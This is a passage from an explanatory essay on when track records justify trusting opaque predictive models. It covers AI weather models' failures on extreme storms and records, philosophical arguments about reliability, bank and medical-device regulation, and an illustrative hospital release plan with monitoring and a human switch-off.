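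The networks trained without any strong tropical storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, although the pressure in every test storm fell below 970. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023, but every forecast from these networks showed it weakening at first. People relying on them would have prepared for a much milder hurricane, and nothing in the output would have warned them. These networks did as well as the others on global weather and on weaker storms, so the usual scores did not reveal this failure.

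The networks could partly transfer what they had learned about hurricanes from one ocean to another. Storms outside the tropics did not help them forecast hurricanes, although the training data included many with equally low pressure. Those storms have a different mechanism. They get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

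FourCastNet is older than today's leading models and takes less computing power to train, so Sun and colleagues were able to train 25 copies. They did not test newer models but expect them to have the same limitation, because those models learn in the same basic way.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied real events beyond the range of the training data. For every point on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

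Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models were usually more accurate. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and that forecasting centres should keep running physical and learned models in parallel.

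A storm can also be rare because of its path. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 104 Pacific storms from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their tracks. Compared with the European Centre's model, Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller for the 83 ordinary storms, 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly, and 32.9% smaller for the seven that looped. Pangu-Weather was therefore less accurate on only one of the two unusual types of track.

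### Is one forecast comparable with another?

Critics of the record study object that the single forecast GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give means something different from a single forecast by HRES. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35, 38 or 41 degrees, and the record is 40. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 38, because that number has the smallest expected squared error. If the temperature reaches 41, breaking the record, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. HRES instead calculates one possible future, so it might forecast any of the three temperatures.

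Scoring only the days on which a record fell creates another problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who forecast 41 every day would look perfect on those days but would raise a false alarm on the other two-thirds of days. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added checks that counted false alarms or selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better.

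Averaging explains why a good learned model would underestimate records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on them. In the example, a run drawn at random from the three possibilities would have an average squared error of (36 + 9 + 0) / 3 = 15 on a record day, compared with 9 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a greater tendency to forecast extremes, or an easier target.

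For temperature, the ranking of the models depended on the data used to score them. Following a common convention, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, the Centre's best estimate of the weather at the time. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when all the models were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models against either standard. The case against the learned models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

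To compare single forecasts, Biegert and colleagues converted each one into probabilities, based on how often different outcomes had followed similar forecasts from the same model. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most useful information about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, the conversion used the same data as the test, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, but a forecaster might not be able to extract all of it in advance.

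### Scoring the whole range of possibilities

Forecasting centres already have a way to express uncertainty. They run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different possible futures, and treat the share of members that break a record as its probability. Newer learned models also produce ensembles. To score an ensemble on extremes without rewarding false alarms, researchers use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score,

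∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, from the record upwards,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and every day counts, whether or not a record falls. In the example, a forecaster who gives each of the three temperatures a one-third chance has an average score of 0.22. Always forecasting 38 scores 0.33, and always forecasting 41 scores 0.67.

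Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used scores of this kind to compare the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They also calculated the Brier score for forecasts of record heat three days ahead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

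A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced its missed records to between 9% and 16%. Part of its weakness was therefore a repeated error that forecasters could correct from its past performance. But the correction improved its Brier score for records by only 14%, so the learned ensembles still had an advantage.

Wessel and colleagues also found that two standard datasets of past weather often differ on which records were broken. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The learned ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, which their developers had used for the last stage of training, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. The researchers therefore scored the forecasts against thermometer readings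 from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. Still, 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, mainly against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat records, by 18% to 34% on the threshold-weighted score. When the threshold was raised above the record by two standard deviations of the yearly extremes, their lead grew to 55% to 62%. But only 28 readings passed that higher threshold, and the physics ensemble had forecast such extremes about eight times too often. Much of the learned models' lead came from avoiding false alarms. At the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext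 2's gain came from cases where no record was broken. Fewer false alarms help people who must decide whether to act on a warning, but this gain is weak evidence that the model forecasts the records themselves better. For wind, three of the four models beat the physics ensemble at the record threshold, while a small version of GenCast did worse than it. Two of those three fell behind the physics ensemble on more extreme winds at longer ranges.

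These results can be reconciled with the experiment on missing storms. Temperatures that are new for London in July have occurred elsewhere, and a network trained on global data may have learned from similar conditions there. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong storms from the training data for the whole of the tropics. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still fail to extrapolate, and show only that any such failure did not make the models' heat forecasts worse than those of the physics ensemble in 2022.

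### Better positions, weaker winds

For hurricanes and typhoons, whether learned models beat physics models depends on which feature of the storm is being forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on storms from every ocean basin. It turned the forecast positions into a probability map and scored how much probability fell near the storm's actual position. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, scored better than the physics ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast scored better on 78%. In an earlier test, an older version of GenCast scored better on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

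The score covers only the ensemble members in which tracking software found the storm. The software found the storm in 79% of FGN's forecasts and 66% of the physics ensemble's, so this restriction doesn't explain FGN's lead. The test also included only known storms, so it could not measure how often a model forecasts a hurricane that never forms.

Both learned models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of the learned models' forecasts was also miscalibrated. An emergency planner might therefore trust FGN for a storm's track but use another source for its wind speed. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite TCBench, a benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles tested, although the benchmark used different models and seasons.

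### Running the weather backwards

A model can forecast well and still behave in ways that the atmosphere cannot. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Physical equations are practically useless for this because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time moves forward, so small errors grow rapidly when a computer runs the equations backwards. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A prediction counted as skilful if its departures from normal had a correlation above 0.6 with the real ones.

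The networks also did not reproduce the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, smaller disturbances grow faster at first, so each improvement to the starting data helps less than the last. In the networks, tiny errors grew as slowly as larger ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both faults, and much of the models' accuracy, to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the variables, at closely spaced times, behaved much more like the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. It had to predict the fast variables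 too, and its errors in them quickly spread to the slow ones, whereas the first network had learned only the fast variables' average effect.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew more like those in physics-based models, but it was skilful for only 2.0 days. It can add an error at each of the 24 steps it takes to cover a day, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment, in which the researchers controlled which variables were missing.

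Models that predict weather without physical equations can still reproduce some physical relationships. In real storms, lower pressure goes with stronger wind, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues found correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, even though both models made the winds too weak. But in FourCastNet, the winds near a storm's centre did not balance the pressure as physics requires. Sun and colleagues found this fault whether or not the training data included strong storms, so it can't explain why only some of their networks failed on Category 5 storms.

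### The hurricane centre

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use Google DeepMind's cyclone model as one source among several. The centre plans to keep using it alongside traditional models through the season to see whether its performance lasts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*. If it does, officials said, they might be able to warn people about hurricanes five days ahead instead of three.

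Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's model performed best of 11 models in 2025 and beat the official forecasts, while the US National Weather Service's physics-based model came last. For Hurricane Melissa, the physics-based model's five-day position errors averaged more than 500 miles because it kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never happened, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo. A forecast based on correct equations can still be wrong because of errors in the starting data or the approximations. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its model helped the centre predict Melissa's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica, and that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

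The result for tracks has held so far in the 2026 season. Lowry reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, September 2026) that DeepMind's model had again beaten the centre's track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Up to 6 September, its lead reached 30% for five-day forecasts, and it roughly matched the centre on storm strength.

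Every storm leaves an observed track, so forecasters can measure how many miles off each model was. Before the outcome is known, they can treat disagreement between models as a warning. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to make errors on the same records, perhaps because they share training data. A physics-based model is therefore a more independent check.

Outside researchers cannot always run these checks. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest models belong to large technology companies and are not publicly available. Van Velthoven and colleagues ask developers to publish archives of their full ensembles so that others can score them against several standards.

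### Why this checking is hard to copy

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, while a hospital waits 90 days for its readmission labels and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Forecasters can also score each global forecast at about a million points. These points are far from independent, but they still provide much more evidence than the handful of dialysis patients in a hospital's test set.

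The physical laws that govern weather also stay the same from year to year and from ocean to ocean. A good record in past seasons is therefore stronger evidence about the next one than it would be in medicine, where a committee can change the definition of a disease. New instruments and a warming climate do still cause distribution shift. If a learned model fails, forecasters can fall back on a physics-based model, which isn't possible for hospital readmissions or civil wars because no one has equations for them.

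Even in weather forecasting, models are hardest to check on the events that matter most. Only a few Category 5 storms occur each year, so it takes time to learn whether a model predicts them poorly, and nobody can measure its accuracy on a kind of storm that has not yet occurred. Developers also use similar networks to simulate the climate decades ahead. Sun and colleagues warn that these simulations may misjudge how often the rarest storms occur. If they do, it could take decades to observe the outcomes that would reveal the error.

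## When do experts and regulators accept a track record in place of an explanation?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge an opaque model as they judge many drugs, by testing whether it works. The argument has five steps:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century on that basis, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood.
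2. Trials can show that such treatments work. They have also exposed treatments that had a convincing rationale but did not work as claimed. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false.
3. Where knowledge of causes is poor, test results are therefore a better reason for trust than an explanation.
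4. Machine-learning models are in the same position as these treatments. They rely on associations, contain no explicit theory of disease and are too complex for a person to follow.
5. Doctors should therefore choose between models by their tested performance. A rule that favours simpler but less accurate models will harm some patients.

The essay *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians against straightforward uses of opaque models, but treats London's argument as the best objection to that advice.

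London proposed that regulators restrict each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, rather than trust every model with a high score. London also proposed that hospitals test each model on varied data and in trials that measure patients' health, then keep auditing it.

London argues that the pneumonia model's low risk estimates for asthma patients were right for standard care, and that nobody should have expected the model to show who could safely go home. London's remedy is to use the model only to predict risk under standard care, and he warns that making it easier to read could even encourage doctors to mistake its associations for causes. But someone first has to notice that predicting this risk is different from deciding who can safely go home, and in this case people found the problem by inspecting a readable model, after accuracy tests had missed it.

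London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *Data over dialogue* (2025) replies that preferring opaque models is a lethal prejudice too, because clinicians who can't follow a model can't properly discuss its recommendations with patients. It isn't always necessary to choose between accuracy and readability, since the readable pneumonia model was also the most accurate that Caruana and colleagues tested.

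### What makes a process reliable

London's argument is incomplete without an explanation of when past success justifies trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. One good cup makes another likely only if the machine is reliable, because a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't have to follow the steps but does need reasons to think the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek identify four sources of such reasons:

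- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match observations.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when infections would peak, but one put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher. The timing is therefore the more credible result.
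- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques used.
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

A track record is only part of this list, and the rest is harder to supply for a predictive model. A learned model has no disease equations for a programmer to check it against. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same data, because they may share a shortcut. The case for trusting a predictive model therefore depends mostly on validation.

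Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning and stressed that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán argues that no score, however high, would justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

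The high score shows that the two sets of photographs differed in some way, as the two sources of COVID-19 X-rays did, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. The result is suspect because nobody has a credible account of how the distance between a person's eyes would reveal a criminal. Experts may therefore need some causal knowledge to recognise a track record that is too good to be true.

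Reliability is also an average, so it gives limited help when a doctor and a model disagree about one patient. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question, the model is right about 90% of patients and the doctor about 85%, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5%, so the model is right in 61% of their disagreements. If an update cuts the model's accuracy to 84%, that figure falls to 48%, and a doctor who still deferred to it would be wrong in slightly more than half of them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), which studies models that developers keep updating, concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements.

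### Does a drug trial support a model tested only for accuracy?

The second step of London's argument relies on trials, which compare what happens to patients with and without a treatment. Most studies of predictive models compare predictions with outcomes instead. The two kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Study | What researchers compare | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
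| Accuracy test | Predictions and recorded outcomes | The predictions are right under the care patients received |
| Drug trial | Patients given the drug and patients not given it | The drug helps patients like these |
| Trial of a model's use | Patients whose clinicians see the predictions and patients whose clinicians don't | Using the model helps patients like these |

A drug company can't show that its drug cures anyone just by predicting who will recover. Nor can an accuracy test show that a model helps patients, as the radiotherapy example showed. The drug analogy therefore supports accepting a model that has passed a trial of its use, such as a cluster randomised trial, but gives little support for accepting one tested only for accuracy. The developers of *OASIS +*, a model that predicts deaths in hospital, believe hospitals should hold models to the same standard as medicines, for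 example by randomising whether a patient's results are available.

Accuracy can be almost enough to justify using a model if trials have already shown what to do about the condition it detects. For example, if trials have shown that treating an eye disease saves sight, a model that detects the disease in photographs only has to find patients like those in the trials. But a sensitive model may also find milder cases than the trials included, and those patients may gain less from treatment.

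A model's trial result may also transfer less reliably than a drug's. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that researchers often expect a drug's effect to hold in ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) adds that a drug has a stable chemical composition, but an AI system changes with its updates and setting. The version in use a year later may therefore differ from the one that passed the trial.

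Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, think the analogy survives if people compare the right things. A drug also works only under certain conditions. Clinical research on a molecule produces information about the dose and timing, the patients it suits and the outcomes it improves, and a doctor uses that information to judge whether a new patient is similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting equivalent information about a model:

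- the circumstances in which it is reliable, including its data, equipment and users
- the measures of its performance, with reasons for choosing them
- its intended uses, with evidence that it can serve them

They distinguish a model's reliability where developers built it from its reliability in a new setting, and this information is meant to support both. But it is harder to use for a model than for a drug. A doctor can compare a patient's age and kidney function with those of the people in a trial, whereas a hospital can't list every way its records differ from the developer's. If the model is opaque, nobody knows which of those differences matter.

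### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain draws a warning from the same drugs. The leaflet for Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) compares using unexplained answers to borrowing money, because society benefits now and has to find the explanation later, if it ever does. Zittrain accepts that this is often worthwhile, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But machine learning extends the practice to almost every field, which worries Zittrain for three reasons.

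One objection to relying on a track record is that people who don't know how a system works can't predict how it will handle unusual cases. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image model classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Other researchers have used similar changes to alter a model's diagnosis of a skin lesion, which someone might do to obtain an insurance payment. A record of accuracy on unaltered images would not have revealed the weakness.

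Systems can also interact in ways that nobody tested. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple rules to price the same second-hand biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At one round a day, a price of $50 would pass $1.7 million in about 44 days, and the cheaper copy did reach that price. Each rule was reasonable alone, so testing them separately would have found nothing wrong. Twenty models that could affect one another form 190 pairs to test, and larger combinations would require more tests.

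The last reason is that companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while funding moves away from the academics who would look for the theory behind them. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies with widely used models would deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them.

London's breast surgery example is a partial reply, since it shows that a theory can be wrong and that people may trust it longer because it sounds plausible. A hospital can also reduce the debt without a theory by using the model only on cases like those it was tested on. Neither reply addresses interactions between models, because each model's track record dates from before the others were in use.

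### Decisions about individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) are much more critical in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of them, including tools that predict crime before trial, child abuse, job performance and loan repayment.

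"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven objections, several of which also apply to hospital models. An accurate prediction doesn't show which action would help, the recorded outcome may differ from the one decision-makers care about, and the training data may not represent the place where the model is used. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the original cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

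Another objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had access to 137 features of each defendant, but a simple formula with two features was almost as accurate. Comparing a model with a simple rule like this one can expose a poor record that would otherwise look respectable.

Predictive models have a fairness problem that better data can't remove. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every defendant either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending. In one group of 100 people, 50 get the high score and 50 the low one, so 40 reoffend. Of the 60 who don't, 20 had the high score, a false positive rate of 33%. In another group of 100, 25 get the high score and 75 the low one, so 30 reoffend. Of the 70 who don't, 10 had the high score, a rate of 14%. When groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect model can't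 in general give them equal false positive rates. Someone has to decide whether calibration or equal false positive rates matters more, and a track record isn't enough to settle that.

The remaining objections are that people change their behaviour to get a better score, and that those who receive a wrong decision often can't contest it. Wang and colleagues judge that none of the eight tools offered a satisfactory way to contest a decision. The second objection shows a limit of London's argument. A trial may replace an explanation as evidence that a model works, but a person may also need an explanation to show that the model was wrong about them, and a good average result doesn't help them do that.

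Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a prediction. Wang and colleagues disagree, and say they have found no case in which someone could choose the best intervention without causal knowledge. Their claim is narrow, because their definition covers only decisions about individuals and so excludes, for example, a hospital predicting readmissions to plan its beds.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. Some of this evidence comes from closely related tools or from their own reasoning, and they deliberately chose consequential cases, so the finding doesn't establish that every such tool has all seven faults. Defenders of these tools can also reply that human judgement is inconsistent and biased, and that fixed rules are often crude. Wang and colleagues concede both points and accept that a flawed model may be legitimate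 if every alternative is worse.

"Against Predictive Optimization" places the burden of proof on developers, treating predictive optimisation as illegitimate unless they can answer each objection, and provides 27 questions for this purpose. It argues for a stricter standard when the decision has severe consequences, when a government makes it, when the person can't go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. London would probably accept much of this, because drug companies also have to produce evidence before doctors can prescribe a new drug, but he disagrees about what the evidence must cover.

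### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance for banks on such evidence. It divided validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

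The new text keeps all three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A track record therefore supplies two of the three parts, and the design review is supposed to supply the third.

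The main change for opaque models is in that review. The agencies now say that evaluating theoretical construction may matter for some models, but that for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or benchmark against other models. SR 11-7 had treated benchmarking as part of ongoing monitoring, but a bank can now use it as evidence of conceptual soundness for a model that has no theory to examine.

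This makes the guidance easier to apply to machine learning, but the substitutes provide weaker evidence. An interpretability measure may show that a credit model relies heavily on a borrower's postcode without showing whether that relationship would survive a recession. Benchmarking can show that two models agree, but both may be wrong if they were trained on data from the same years of economic growth. Outcomes analysis is also incomplete, because a bank can observe repayment only by the people it lends to.

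The guidance also addresses problems that a good score can't reveal. The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and that using a model for a new purpose may require more analysis. They recommend assessing the combined risk from models that depend on one another or share data, as in Zittrain's bookselling example. A bank's inventory of its models is a small, private version of Zittrain's balance sheet. The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who know enough to assess a model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed.

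SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7, in some respects. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model and its use. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

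The guidance isn't binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models, except generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

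### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies can sell them, but its expectations for what happens afterwards are less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes as a comprehensive approach to managing risk over a device's whole life, including after release. The draft was not yet final at the end of September 2025, according to BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for documents it will publish as resources permit.

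The FDA also lets a company make planned changes to a model without a new application each time, if the agency has authorised a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* set out the final recommendations in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these are not binding, but that the device must remain safe and effective after any change. Such plans partly answer the objection that a model, unlike a drug, doesn't stay the same. They cover only changes that the company makes on purpose, so they don't help when an unchanged model is used on different patients.

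On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to deal with that problem. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) said that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked what people measure after release, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. The request was for discussion only and proposed no new rules.

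The trade associations AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association replied that the existing rules were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They pointed to quality-management rules that already apply to every device, such as the duties to handle complaints and collect feedback. Complaints work well for a pump that stops, because the nurse can see the fault, but badly for a risk estimate. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of returning and the patient returns, nobody can tell from that case whether the estimate was wrong.

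The American Hospital Association asked for changes to the system for reporting harm, which has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none specific to AI. The association counted more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved, most within the past three years. Few companies seem to have filled the gap voluntarily, since 9% of registered tools had a surveillance plan in a review that Dolin and colleagues cited.

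The FDA's new quality-management regulation for devices in general took effect in 2026. In *AI as health care*, the lawyers Scott, Prebula and Kontos write that frameworks for measuring real-world performance were "yet to come". They also report that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of some decision-support tools if clinicians can independently review the analysis behind a recommendation. In these cases an explanation partly replaces a track record, the reverse of what London proposed. The policy is reasonable if clinicians check the analysis and can recognise a mistake, but many would not have questioned a rule as plausible as "more tissue removed, less cancer".

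The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models. Article 72 requires them to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, with effort proportionate to the risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply its high-risk rules to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

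### A release decision for one model

None of these rules tells a hospital whether to switch on a particular model. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts readmission within 90 days and is about to start a programme of home visits (all the figures are invented). Its nurses can make 110 visits a month, and a randomised trial elsewhere found that such visits prevent a quarter of readmissions at every level of risk. Before the visits begin, the hospital runs the model silently for three months, then waits another three for the last outcomes. It compares the model with a simple rule, which selects patients who had at least two admissions in the past year:

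| | Patients selected | Returned within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model (risk above 35%) | 360 | 144 (40%) |
| Simple rule | 360 | 108 (30%) |

If the trial's result holds locally, 100 visits to patients selected by the model would prevent 100 × 40% × 1/4 = 10 readmissions, compared with 7.5 for the simple rule. The 10-point difference between 40% and 30% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the model's advantage is probably real but may be small. The hospital decides to release the model under written conditions.

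Staff may use the model only to offer home visits, in addition to usual care, to adults going home from general medical wards. They may not use it to delay a discharge or to reduce care for patients with low scores. The model does not cover dialysis patients, because the silent run included too few of them to test it on that group. The hospital reserves ten visits a month for dialysis patients and others outside the model's scope, and doctors choose who receives them.

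The model flags about 120 patients a month for the other 100 visits, so a lottery decides which 20 don't get one. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce resources because they reflect how little anyone can predict. The lottery also gives the hospital a random group of flagged patients who received no visit, and the hospital can use their outcomes to check whether the model is still accurate.

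The hospital bases its alarm threshold on the comparison with the simple rule, which shows that the model is worth keeping only while more than 30% of flagged patients would return without a visit. Over six months about 120 flagged patients lose the lottery, and 48 of them should return if the true rate is still 40%. The hospital sets the alarm to go off if 40 or fewer return. At any one check, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% if nothing has changed, and the chance of an alarm is about 82% if the rate has fallen to 30%. With a threshold of 36, the chance of a false alarm would be about 2%, but the hospital would miss such a fall almost half the time. It prefers the higher threshold because a false alarm does little harm. While staff investigate, they use the simple rule, which prevents 2.5 fewer readmissions a month than the model.

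At each check, the hospital also recalculates the return rate for the simple rule, because a new treatment could lower everyone's risk without changing the model's advantage over that rule. Because outcomes take 90 days to observe, it also runs a faster check on the model's inputs. If laboratory results are missing for more than 5% of patients, up from the usual 1%, staff stop using the model that day.

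The senior nurse who runs the visits may switch the model off at any time, without asking the developers or the managers who bought it. Switching it back on requires approval from a reviewer who did not build the model, understands the statistics and has the authority to refuse. This follows the bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge. A retrained version needs a new silent run, unless the hospital approved that type of change and a test for it in advance.

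If the model stops, staff fall back on the simple rule, which they can apply by counting admissions in the patient's record. They practise using it for a day before release so that visits can continue.

The lottery also tests whether the visits work. After a year, about 1,200 flagged patients will have had a visit and 240 will not have had one. If visits work as well here as in the trial, 30% of the first group and 40% of the second should return, a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about 7. If the two groups return equally often, the hospital should reconsider the visits, however accurate the model is.
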